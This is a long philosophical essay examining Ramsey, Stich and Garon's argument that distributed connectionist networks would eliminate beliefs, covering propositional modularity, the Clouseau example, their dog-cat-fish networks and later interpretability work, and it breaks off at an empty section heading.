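# The natural kinds argument against connectionism, and whether trained networks can have propositional modularity

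## Beliefs, eliminativism and connectionist networks

Connectionism is a movement in cognitive science that tries to explain thought and memory with artificial neural networks, which are collections of simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections. Eliminativism here is the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if a certain family of connectionist models gives the right account of human memory, then beliefs do not exist.

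Suppose somebody trains a network to judge sentences true or false, and it learns to answer "true" to "dogs have fur". The network doesn't store that fact separately. The connections that produce this answer also produce the right answers about cats, fish and fins. Ramsey and colleagues thought that nothing in such a network could be the belief that dogs have fur, for two reasons. First, on the common-sense view, a belief plays a causal role in some episodes of thinking and not in others, and they could find nothing in the network that behaves this way. Second, according to the natural kinds argument, two networks can both store the fact that dogs have fur and yet share no feature, describable in connectionist terms, that would make "believes that dogs have fur" a category fit for science.

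### Folk psychology and the denial of belief

A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Believing, hoping and fearing that the train is late are different attitudes to the same proposition. People routinely explain each other's behavior by such states. For example, John went into the kitchen because he wanted a beer and believed there was one in the refrigerator (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Connectionism*). Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. Many of them, following Wilfrid Sellars's work in the 1950s, regard it as a theory that posits unobserved beliefs and desires and has its own rough laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a sample law: someone who desires X, and believes that the best way to get X is by doing Y, will tend to do Y, barring certain conditions.

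If folk psychology is a theory, it can be false. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) concluded that common-sense psychology is "a radically false theory" which a completed neuroscience will displace. Ramsey and colleagues defined eliminativism more simply, as the view that the things in some category do not exist. By that definition, nearly everyone is an eliminativist about witches. They also focused more narrowly than Churchland, on beliefs and remembered facts, though they thought their argument applied to the other propositional attitudes too.

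They assumed that folk psychology is a theory and admitted that some philosophers reject the assumption. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an eliminativist only needs the premise that people have a concept of belief that assigns some properties to beliefs. If nothing has properties anything like those, the concept is empty, whether or not it is part of a theory.

### When a new theory abolishes the things in the old one

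Early eliminativists wavered between saying that there are no mental states, only brain states, and saying that mental states exist but are just brain states. The second claim is ordinary materialism, which doesn't eliminate mental states. William Lycan and George Pappas argued this in 1972, and two years later Steven Savitt introduced the terms that philosophers have used since. An ontologically conservative theory change keeps the entities of the old theory, perhaps under a much revised description, while an ontologically radical change drops them.

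Ramsey and colleagues relied on the contrast between theory changes that keep the old theory's posits and those that eliminate them, because they saw that refuting a theory is not enough to show that the things it posits do not exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that Copernicus and Galileo showed that the planets he described do not exist. In other cases, scientists identify the old posit with something in the new theory, as they did temperature with mean molecular kinetic energy and genes with sequences of polynucleotide bases. By contrast, they concluded that caloric and phlogiston, the stuff chemists once thought burning bodies give off, do not exist.

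Caloric is the best example of a radical theory change. Stich described its history at some length in *From connectionism to eliminativism* (1988), two years before the joint paper. Lavoisier attributed heat to an "exquisitely elastic fluid" that permeates all bodies, and Sadi Carnot still treated this fluid as flowing out of a reservoir when he worked on what became the second law of thermodynamics. The research programme was sophisticated and for a long time successful. The kinetic theory then made more predictions, and more accurate ones, without a fluid or laws for its flow. People who accepted the new theory concluded that caloric does not exist.

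Physicists could have said instead that caloric is molecular motion, and that their predecessors had merely been wrong about some of its properties. Ramsey and colleagues had no general explanation of why nobody did, and they thought that the philosophy of science had none either. They took the posits of the old theory and looked for anything in the new one that could be identified with them. If the new posits seem "deeply and fundamentally different" from the old, the change is radical. They conceded that there is no measure of this sort of difference and that the verdict is "bound to be a judgment call".

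Philosophers differ widely on how wrong a theory must be before we conclude that the things it describes do not exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon cite Paul Feyerabend and William Lycan as near the two extremes. For Feyerabend, fairly small differences between an old theory and a new one were enough to suspect that the old theory's entities did not exist. Lycan was willing to give up much of what common sense holds about belief and still say that the word "belief" refers to some information-bearing inner state, which a mature psychology will describe properly. The reply to Lycan was that by the same reasoning one could say that phlogiston existed after all, because it was really oxygen and chemists had been very wrong about it. This is a fair objection to unlimited leniency, but it does not settle whether belief is more like phlogiston or more like the planets, which existed even though early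 astronomers were wrong about them. Some later critics of the argument addressed this question using theories of how words refer.

A new science might fail to vindicate an old category, which is a weaker result than elimination but easy to confuse with it. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares this to quantum physics, which does not vindicate the common-sense ontology of middle-sized objects but does not imply that there are no tables or chairs. Similarly, botany has no use for the category of weeds, because it cuts across natural kinds of plant and depends on what gardeners want, but a garden can still be full of weeds. Ramsey, in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, insists on distinguishing "there are no such things" from "this is a bad category for science", and complains that philosophers have been calling both eliminativism. *Method Before Ontology* disputes where the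 line runs, and does not accept that proposals to break up a category such as emotion or pain are merely conservative. The dispute matters here because the natural kinds argument is in the first place an argument about a category. Someone who accepts all of it might still ask whether beliefs do not exist, like caloric, or exist but form a bad category for science, like weeds.

### How a network holds what it has learned

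The networks in question are feed-forward, meaning that activity passes in one direction, from a layer of input units through one or more layers of hidden units to a layer of output units. Each unit has a numerical activation, and each connection has a numerical weight. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) gives the basic rule that one unit's influence on the next is the first unit's activation times the weight of the connection between them. A positive weight excites the receiving unit, and a negative weight inhibits it.

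A hidden or output unit adds up everything that reaches it, adds a constant of its own called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function that keeps the result within bounds. With $y_i$ for the activation of a sending unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ for the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $b_j$ for the bias, the total input to unit $j$ is

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i + b_j$$

and a usual choice for its activation is $y_j = 1/(1+e^{-x_j})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Take a unit with two inputs, active at 1 and at 0.5, over connections with weights 2 and −4, and give it a bias of 0.5. The total is 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the activation comes out at about 0.62. Nothing more complicated than this happens anywhere in the network.

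Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start as small random numbers, and a learning procedure adjusts them. The standard procedure is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made famous. The trainer presents an input, lets activity run forward to the output units, and compares each output $y$ with the desired value $d$. The total error is half the sum of the squared differences, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum (y-d)^2$, taken over all output units and all training cases. A second pass then runs backwards from the output layer. It uses the chain rule of calculus to work out, for each weight in the network, how much a small change in that weight would change the error. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces it:

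$$\Delta w = -\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. Biases change in the same way. After many repetitions the outputs are close to the desired ones. One can picture all this as the movement of a single point through weight space, a space with one dimension for every weight and bias, so that each point in it is one complete setting of the network. Rumelhart and colleagues said outright that the procedure, in that form, was not a plausible model of learning in brains. That bears less on the 1990 argument than it may seem to, since the argument depends on how a finished network stores information, and other ways of setting the weights might leave it stored in the same manner.

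The trainer specifies what the outputs should be but not what the hidden units should do. During training, these units take on whatever roles help reduce the error. Whether anyone can identify those roles afterwards is a separate question, discussed below.

Much of the later debate depends on the distinction between activations and weights. An activation pattern is the units' response to a single input, and the next input replaces it. Weights and biases stay fixed after training, and connectionists usually regard them as holding the network's knowledge. When the network is idle or processing a question about fish, the activation pattern for "dogs have fur" is absent, but the weights will produce it again given the right input.

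### Localist, distributed and subsymbolic coding

The simplest way to make a network represent things is to give each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. One unit might stand for being a dog and another for having fur, and a strong positive connection between them could be regarded as the network's record that dogs have fur. One could identify that record and delete it.

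In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. Each connection strength also helps to store many patterns so that, as Hinton and colleagues put it, one cannot point to a particular place where the memory of a particular item is. They saw this as an advantage because it lets a network generalise without extra machinery. For example, when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights that act on the chimpanzee pattern. Because the gorilla pattern is similar, its effects change too, and the network becomes more likely to indicate that gorillas like onions. A localist network would need extra machinery to do this, because changing the connections of the chimpanzee unit does not affect the gorilla unit.

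"Subsymbolic" is Smolensky's term, and it describes what individual units mean. The basic elements of a traditional cognitive model are symbols, which stand for things people consciously think about, such as dogs or fur. In a subsymbolic model, the basic elements are the activities of single units. These correspond to something finer-grained than such concepts, and it takes many of them to play the role of one symbol. They are also used only in numerical calculation, whereas a program can move, copy or match symbols.

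Fodor and Pylyshyn vigorously defended the traditional models in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which calls them Classical and traces them back to the designs of Turing and von Neumann. On the Classical view, thinking consists of operations on symbolic expressions that are built from parts, much as sentences are. Their main argument against connectionism was that mental abilities come in related families. A person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as one would expect if both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. They argued that a network does not guarantee that these abilities occur together.

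Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that connectionists, too, believe in inner states that represent the world, and held that subsymbolic theories merely "slice them thinner". They also thought that the choice between localist and distributed coding would usually matter little for their purposes. It mattered a great deal to Ramsey and colleagues, because in a network with one unit for each concept and one connection for each fact, a defender of beliefs could identify particular parts as beliefs, even if the network lacks the sentence-like structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded.

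### Which networks the argument is about

Ramsey and colleagues therefore did not take on connectionism as a whole. They picked out a class of models by three conditions:

1. The model's weights and biases encode information in a widely distributed way, so that one cannot isolate the representation of a particular proposition among them.
2. The individual hidden units have no comfortable symbolic reading.
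3. The modeller offers the network as an account of cognition itself, and not as an account of how some lower-level machinery carries out a cognitive process that another theory describes.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon did not claim that this class has sharp boundaries. They thought that subsymbolic models typically, perhaps always, store information in a widely distributed way. But training by backpropagation does not by itself make hidden units uninterpretable. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, to name a relative when given a person and a relationship. It learned from 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and then got the other four right. Of the six hidden units that encoded people, one mainly separated English from Italian, another tracked a person's generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. These units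 are fairly easy to interpret, even though the network represents each person as a pattern across all six. So we have to examine a trained network to find out whether it belongs to the class, and a quick look at the weights may not be enough.

The requirement that the model be a cognitive one is the most philosophically important of the three, and the only one that does not describe the network. The same wiring can meet it or fail it, depending on what someone claims for it. Touretzky and Hinton built a network with distributed representations that runs a production system, a classic symbolic program made of if-then rules. Anyone who offered that network as a model of the mind would be saying that the mind follows symbolic rules, and that the network shows how neurons might carry them out. Beliefs would then be safe at the level of the rules, however scattered their storage was lower down.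 Hinton and colleagues recommended viewing distributed representations in general this way. They warned against treating them as an alternative to schemes like semantic networks, which store each fact as a labelled node with links, and saw them instead as one way of implementing such schemes, with some unexpected powers added. Some of the people who did most to develop distributed coding therefore did not hold the position that the 1990 argument needs.

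Smolensky compared the relation between connectionist and traditional models to the relation between quantum and classical mechanics. Both operate at the same level of explanation, and the newer theory is deeper and more accurate. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that the two kinds of model compete but doubted the comparison, because the move to quantum mechanics was arguably a conservative change. They thought the replacement of caloric by the kinetic theory of heat was a better parallel. They spent most of their paper defending that parallel by contrasting a certain kind of connectionist network with what they call propositional modularity, the common-sense commitment to beliefs as discrete, meaningful and causally active states.

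### A conditional thesis

Ramsey, Stich and Garon defended a conditional claim that if connectionist models of the specified sort turn out to be right about human memory, then there are no propositional attitudes. They did not argue that the models are right, and said it was too early to tell. When critics objected that their demonstration networks were tiny and would never scale up to a human stock of beliefs, they gave a few replies in defence of the networks, then added that they did not strictly need them, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. This is logically correct, but it is a weak defence, because we would learn nothing about beliefs from a conditional that is true only for that reason.

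The conditional can support two opposite conclusions. Someone confident that the mind is such a network can conclude that there are no beliefs, while someone who finds that conclusion preposterous can conclude that the mind is not such a network. Ramsey and colleagues expected this and quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "one man's ponens is another man's tollens", after the Latin names for the two forms of inference. They even thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn might welcome the argument as one more reason to reject connectionism as a theory of cognition. Eliminativists and opponents of connectionism who use the argument both need distributed storage to imply the absence of beliefs. A critic who shows that it doesn't can therefore answer both without having to decide whether the brain is a network of this kind.

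## What propositional modularity requires of a belief

Whether distributed storage rules out beliefs depends on what counts as a belief. Ramsey and colleagues set three conditions, which they call propositional modularity, a term from Stich's earlier work. On their account, common sense treats beliefs and other propositional attitudes as states that are functionally discrete, are semantically interpretable, and help cause other attitudes and ultimately behavior. Other philosophers deny that common sense assumes this much. But the conditions are fairly precise, and a network could meet some but not others.

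### Meaning, discreteness and causal role

A state is semantically interpretable if it represents something in particular, so that one can say which proposition it stands for and whether that proposition is true. Everyday explanation depends on this. People who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. People who believe that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learn that there is snow in the mountains, typically come to believe that the train will be late. These generalisations identify beliefs by their content and use that content to predict what the beliefs will do. (For this reason Ramsey and colleagues thought that common sense treats "believes that p" as a projectable predicate, one fit for lawlike generalisations, and the natural kinds argument starts from there.)

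Propositional modularity therefore requires that states play their causal role because they are discrete and have the meanings they have, as Bogdan makes explicit in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*. A state could have both a meaning and effects without meeting this requirement. If someone lights a fire with a letter, for example, the letter has an effect, but not because of the words on it.

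A state is functionally discrete if, among other things, a person can gain or lose it by itself. The 1990 paper gives the easily understood example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but having forgotten nothing else. The belief must be able to change separately, but it need not be stored in a separate place. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, and an engineer who looked through them might be unable to point to the sentence. But an engineer who knew enough about the system could erase that sentence and leave all the others intact, so the sentences are functionally discrete.

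The remaining condition is that attitudes cause other attitudes and behavior. Suppose Alice went to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it there. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be in. Either pair of desire and belief could have caused her to go, or both could have. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which did. Perhaps she went only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, and her desire to send e-mail played no part, although it might have caused her to go if she had had no other reason.

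### Inspector Clouseau and individual efficacy

The same thing can happen with beliefs and inferences. The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from the belief about the hotel, from the belief about the train, or from both. He may have believed for months that the hotel was closed without using that belief here.

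Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, used the Clouseau case to illustrate the principle of individual efficacy, a name he took from the philosopher Andy Clark. The principle says that it typically makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a causal role in a given episode of thinking, and that the question typically has a definite answer. The hotel belief and the train belief are two states, since Clouseau could lose either one and keep the other. Each can produce the conclusion but need not do so every time, so it is a further fact whether the hotel belief was active on this occasion. Clark accepts individual efficacy but rejects propositional modularity. He tried to identify the active belief by asking what would have happened without it, and Stich used the Clouseau case against that attempt.

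Stich regarded the principle as a consequence of propositional modularity, but whether it follows depends on how strictly one defines "functionally discrete". If every belief stored in a memory contributed a little to every inference, one could still add and erase beliefs singly, and each would have a meaning and some effects. But the answer to the question about the hotel belief would always be yes, whereas on the common-sense view it can be no. In replying to critics, Ramsey and colleagues ruled out such a memory by requiring that a belief be able to interact with others in some episodes and stay inert in others.

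This is the most demanding part of propositional modularity. We could check Henry's case by comparing his memory before and after the nap and looking for a missing item. No such comparison would help with Clouseau, who has the same beliefs, hears the same story and reaches the same conclusion whichever route he takes. Even a complete record of his memory and of what he heard and said would not show which belief he used. The difference has to lie in the process that led from the story to his conclusion, and that process has to involve some stored beliefs and leave others out. Clouseau may also have worked everything out some time ago and now be reporting an old belief, and an account of his memory should let us distinguish that case too.

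In a review of Keith Frankish's *Mind and Supermind*, Toribio describes a distinction between sustaining and dynamic causes. A sustaining cause is a standing state that a trigger needs in order to have its effect, as a struck match needs oxygen to light. A dynamic cause is an individual event that brings the effect about. Individual efficacy requires that Clouseau's belief about the hotel be able to do something at a particular time, and not just form part of the standing condition of his mind. Frankish thinks that philosophers who do without separately stored beliefs can only treat beliefs as sustaining causes. Toribio disagrees and suggests that they could treat the whole class of physical states that may carry the relevant information as the dynamic cause. That might work, but we would still need to say whether a state in that class was active when Clouseau made his inference.

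### A memory that meets the conditions

Ramsey and colleagues illustrated propositional modularity with a semantic network, a type of memory model that Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed around 1970. In their version, each proposition in memory has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. When someone asks the model a question, activation spreads along the links. Deleting the node for "cats have paws" and its links leaves the rest of the network unchanged, as Henry's case requires. A search can also end without activating that node, so for any question there is a fact about which memories the model used. Content matters too, because psychologists test such models with generalisations about content. For example, they assume that people who hear that the policeman arrested the hippie have a certain probability of remembering that he did.

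Other models resembled semantic networks in this respect. Some stored sentence-like strings of symbols and moved them individually from long-term memory into a smaller working memory, and others stored beliefs as sets of production rules. In all these models, some memories are active during a given task while others are dormant.

The semantic network serves here only as an example of a memory with discrete beliefs, so its mixed record as a theory of human memory does not matter. In Collins and Quillian's original design, "is a" links run from Airedale to dog, from dog to mammal and from mammal to animal, and the model stores the fact that animals breathe only once, at the top. Confirming that Airedales breathe means following the links all the way up, so people should take longer when there are more steps. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, tested this with invented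 materials to keep familiarity with real dogs and birds from interfering. The results fitted the prediction in only one of their four experiments, in which people learned the hierarchy as pairs of made-up category names. They did not fit it in the other three, including one with nested categories of artificial bugs. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people can store a hierarchy and reason their way up it, but find this difficult and avoid it whenever possible. The results fitted better with models that represent each concept by its features and compare those features. This counts against the hierarchy but not against discreteness, since one can also remove a single feature from a list.

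### What Henry forgets along with the keys

In the hierarchy, deleting the fact that animals breathe also prevents the model from working out that Airedales or canaries breathe. Frances Egan raised a similar problem for people in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, doubting whether anyone can lose exactly one belief. In Egan's version of the example, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, and so also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that nobody can currently reach him by phone. By common-sense standards, these are different beliefs, so Henry has lost several. If he forgets about the car keys, he presumably also loses the belief that they are somewhere cold.

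Egan treated this as a qualification and granted that common sense is committed to "something like" propositional modularity. This leaves a weaker kind of discreteness, in which a person can gain or lose a belief, along with whatever obviously depends on it, without changing unrelated beliefs. Henry may lose several beliefs about his keys at once while keeping his beliefs about train times. Individual efficacy needs the same adjustment. It is enough that Clouseau can use his beliefs about the hotel without using his beliefs about the train, so nobody has to decide whether he also used the belief that some building in the village is closed.

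The weaker version is also the fair one to apply to networks, because traditional symbolic models don't meet the requirement that every belief be separately erasable either. Egan pointed out that these models do not have enough data structures for everything a person believes. Defenders of these models therefore distinguish core beliefs, which the system stores explicitly, from derivative ones, which they explain as dispositions.

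Propositional modularity also allows beliefs to depend on one another for their content. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without many other beliefs about cars, keys and refrigerators. They claimed only that once Henry has these background beliefs, he can gain or lose the belief about the keys while his other beliefs remain unchanged. They also accepted that one new belief often leads to others. When Henry learns where the keys are, he may conclude that they are not in his jacket pocket. But he may fail to draw such conclusions, and he could go on searching the bedroom for keys that he has long believed to be in the refrigerator.

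### Modular faculties and the language of thought

Propositional modularity is easy to confuse with the better-known modularity thesis of Fodor's *Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor's thesis is a version of the claim that the mind has faculties, and its modules are whole systems, such as those for analysing visual shapes or parsing sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives nine marks of a module. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that the system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and found them equal. Fodor thought that the central systems, in which people form their beliefs, are not modular in this sense. One can therefore hold, as he did, that beliefs are discrete states and that the system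 containing them is not a module.

For the same reason, evidence of separate faculties is not evidence of discrete beliefs. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six language models on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They estimated which of a model's neurons mattered most for each task by comparing pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9% when the tasks were in the same area and 3.0% when they were in different areas. When the researchers replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with values from altered problems, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5% on tasks in other areas.

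These models thus have partly separate systems that one can impair selectively, which is one of Fodor's marks of modularity, although Han and colleagues did not test for encapsulation. Their result does not show how a model stores individual facts. A network could keep everything it has learned about animals in one faculty, with every weight in that faculty helping to store each of those facts.

The language of thought hypothesis, which Fodor also defended, is about beliefs themselves, but it is a stronger claim than propositional modularity. It holds that to believe that p is to stand in a certain computational relation to an internal sentence that means p, and that these sentences are built from reusable parts. If true, it explains why beliefs are discrete, meaningful and causally active. But a memory with one switch for each belief, and no parts shared between them, could satisfy propositional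 modularity without any inner language, and Egan notes that some localist networks are also compatible with propositional modularity. Frankish (2004), in *Propositional modularity*, treats the thesis as a claim about how people store and process their attitudes, and distinguishes it from a related claim about their concepts.

Bogdan thinks eliminativists need the stronger condition that beliefs are structured as well as discrete, which he calls syntactic modularity. He argues that a mental sentence represents and causes things only through its parts, so we cannot understand how its meaning could produce its effects if we leave it unanalysed. Belief reports are sensitive to those parts too. Someone who does not realise that Istanbul and Constantinople are the same city can believe that Istanbul is in Turkey without believing that Constantinople is. Bogdan doubts, however, that common sense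 is committed to syntactic modularity. He may be right that discrete beliefs would need internal structure to work. But Ramsey and colleagues were wise to use the weaker condition, because a network without discrete beliefs has no discrete, structured beliefs either, and an argument that assumes less is harder to rebut.

### Tests for a belief in a network

One further requirement is implicit in these cases, which is that beliefs last. Ramsey and colleagues ask whether kangaroos are marsupials, and expect that their readers have believed so for years, though probably without using the belief earlier that day. People have a great many beliefs in this idle condition at the same time. With this addition, there are five tests for any state of a trained network that someone proposes to identify with a belief:

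1. It represents a particular proposition, and it has its effects because of that content.
2. One can add or remove it, together with whatever obviously depends on it, and leave unrelated beliefs as they were.
3. It persists, alongside many other beliefs, while the network is idle or processing something else.
4. It can help to produce other beliefs or behavior.
5. It can also stay inactive in an episode where it would have been relevant, and there is usually a fact about whether it did.

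## Two small networks and the argument from holistic storage

Ramsey and colleagues built two small networks to show what a memory without discrete beliefs might look like. Network A judges whether simple statements about dogs, cats and fish are true. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training adjusts 73 numbers, made up of 68 connection weights and a bias for each hidden unit and the output unit.

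### How Network A judges a statement

The network receives each statement as a string of 16 binary digits, one for each input unit. The first eight digits stand for the animal and the last eight for the feature. This table shows the codes and the answers the network learned. A dash marks a combination that was not in the training set, and the last row applies only to Network B.

| Feature | Code | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
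|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |
| eggs | 11001000 | – | – | true (B only) |

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on its sixteen statements by backpropagation. They counted outputs near 1 as "true" and outputs near 0 as "false", and stopped training when the network's output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

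The input for "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, which turns on input units 1, 2, 7, 8 and 13 to 16. Each hidden unit adds its bias to the eight weights from these units and converts the total into an activation. The four activations are (21, 75, 73, 12), apparently as percentages of the maximum. If the units use the function given earlier, the totals behind these activations are about −1.3, 1.1, 1.0 and −2.0. The output unit multiplies each activation by a separate weight and adds the results to its own bias. The second hidden unit is about six times as active as the fourth, so a weight of the same size would change the output unit's total about six times as much. That total has to exceed about 2.2 for the output to pass 0.9.

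The same weights also produce the other fifteen answers. "Cats have fur" activates six of the eight input units that "dogs have fur" activates, and even "fish have scales" activates two of them.

### Two statements the network had not seen

Network A also correctly classified some propositions that were not in its training set. It was trained on the propositions that dogs have legs and that cats have fur, paws and fleas, but on nothing about whether cats have legs. When tested, it classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false. Ramsey and colleagues cited both results against critics who said that such networks cannot generalise.

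These results are less impressive than they look, because the input codes contain most of the answer. The code for every feature that dogs and cats have in the table has four or six active input units, while the codes for scales, fins and gills have two each. A network could therefore get all sixteen statements right with one rule: a feature belongs to dogs and cats if its code has at least four active units, and to fish otherwise. The rule also gives the right answers for cats' legs and cats' scales, and two hidden units would be enough to compute it.

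We can't tell from a single hidden pattern whether Network A learned this rule. If it did, some of its hidden units might be fairly easy to interpret, which would make it a poor example of the subsymbolic networks that the argument is about. It would also be odd to say it remembers sixteen facts when it had learned one regularity in how someone wrote them down.

### The argument in steps

Connectionists call this kind of storage superpositional because the same weights store many items at once. Classical systems instead keep each piece of information in its own memory register and find it by numerical address, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

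The codes show that no part of Network A works for one statement alone. The ninth and tenth input units are off in all sixteen statements, so the eight weights leading from them have no effect on the answers. Each of the remaining 60 weights affects the answers to at least five statements. All sixteen answers depend on the weights from the first two input units, the weights into the output unit, and all five biases.

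From this sort of storage, Ramsey and colleagues argued roughly as follows:

1. Network A stores information about sixteen propositions, but no distinct state or part of it represents any one of them.
2. Whenever the network answers a question, many weights, biases and hidden units take part, and each of these helps to encode many propositions.
3. So it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in a particular answer.
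4. On the common-sense view, there is generally a fact about whether a particular belief played a causal role in a particular episode.
5. So nothing in Network A is a belief as common sense conceives of beliefs.
6. If human memory works in this way, there are no beliefs.

The last step also needs the judgment that the change of theory would be radical, as it was with caloric.

The inference to the third step is the most doubtful. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* gives a similar series of steps and objects that a representation need not be a discrete, identifiable part to have effects. A pattern spread over many weights could have effects as a whole, and Egan points out that Ramsey and colleagues never argued that distributed representations do nothing. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the whole argument. If all sixteen stored propositions affected every answer, they would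 have causal roles, but the network would use all of them every time, and Clouseau's case depends on some being used while others are not. A full answer needs a distributed network in which one stored item is active while another stays inert, which *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994) set out to provide.

Network A is also a poor test case for Clouseau's kind of inference, because it only judges individual statements and never combines two stored facts to reach a third. Its answer to "cats have legs" comes closest. We might ask whether that answer came from what it had learned about dogs' legs or about cats' paws. Training another copy without "dogs have legs" could show whether that statement's presence in training affected the answer, but not which stored item caused the answer when the network gave it. The question about causal roles may seem senseless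 here partly because the network does so little, and not only because its storage is distributed.

### Network B and one extra fact

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way, with "fish have eggs" added to the other sixteen statements. They thought it "quite senseless" to ask which part of Network B stores the added fact or whether that fact was active in a given episode, although a semantic network allows both questions. The two networks differed in many places, but the differences did not correspond in any systematic way to the presence of one more belief. (They also used the pair to argue that networks which store the same fact do not form a natural kind.)

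Ramsey and colleagues described no control for their comparison of Networks A and B. Backpropagation starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same statements can end up with quite different weights. To find out how much of the difference between A and B came from the added statement about fish eggs, one would have to compare that difference with the difference between A and a second network trained on the original sixteen statements.

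The input codes also make it possible to add this particular fact without changing anything else that Network A has learned. "Fish have eggs" turns on the ninth and tenth input units, which are off for all the other statements. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit it comes from, so in Network A the eight weights from these two units simply keep their random starting values. Suppose somebody takes the finished Network A and resets only those eight weights so that, for each hidden unit $j$,

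$$w_{j,9}+w_{j,10}=w_{j,11}+w_{j,12}-w_{j,13}$$

"Fish have eggs" will then send every hidden unit the same total as "fish have scales" does, so the network will classify it as true. The other sixteen outputs won't change. One could remove the fact again by choosing values that give it the same totals as "fish have fleas", which the network classifies as false.

In this one case, then, one can add or remove a proposition without changing the others, much as Henry could forget where his keys were. The widespread differences between A and B come from training a network on all seventeen statements together, and storing the extra fact does not require them. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, held that a network can store most new inputs with fairly small changes to its existing connections, and concluded that one can identify the same representation in networks with somewhat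 different backgrounds. Adding the proposition about eggs is an example of such a change, though an unusually easy one.

These eight weights are far from being a full-blown belief, however. They would also affect "cats have eggs", so they concern eggs in general, and they belong to a single proposition only because the training set contains no other proposition about eggs. They have no effect on questions that aren't about eggs. So they definitely play no part when the network answers a question about fins, but there is no case where they could have helped it reach some other conclusion and happened not to. They meet the requirement of separate removal but not the requirement of individual efficacy. None of the other sixteen facts has weights of its own.

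### Could there be a hidden code?

Some critics suggested that the networks might store propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed, as a word processor does with its scattered sentences. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not come close to proving such a covert code impossible, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought critics had to show that such a code was likely, since its bare possibility was hardly a threat.

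It is easy to build a network in which every unit is shared but the code is orderly. *Computation in Superposition* describes a hand-built layer of six neurons that recognises the names of famous athletes. Each neuron helps to recognise four athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. Peyton Manning, for example, activates the first, third and fifth. The network adds up the active neurons, subtracts 2.5, and outputs "famous" if the result is above zero, so three neurons must be active. The made-up name Peyton Ruth does not reach the threshold. No single neuron stands for Manning, but the information about him is easy to read with a list of which athletes go with which neurons. Without that list, somebody who looked at the neurons one at a time might conclude that the information was hopelessly scattered.

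A person designed that code, so the example doesn't show that training produces codes like it. It does show that shared units are weak evidence against a discrete code, and Ramsey and colleagues relied heavily on the sharing of units and weights in Network A. They also claimed that nothing in the network is a belief, and one would normally want a systematic search before accepting such a sweeping claim. Researchers have since looked for orderly codes in larger networks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) did this by analysing the signs of weights and biases, although a code for features is not necessarily a code for beliefs.

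A defender of folk psychology could also accept that nobody can readily identify symbols in Network A and deny that this is a problem, because a theory of cognition that refers to beliefs does not have to say that they will be easy to find. The network could then supplement such a theory instead of competing with it. Ramsey and colleagues had excluded this option by limiting their thesis to networks offered as rival theories of cognition. But whether a network contains beliefs depends on how it works, not on whether someone calls it a rival, and the difficulty of identifying its symbols does not show that it contains none.

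### Beliefs as activation patterns

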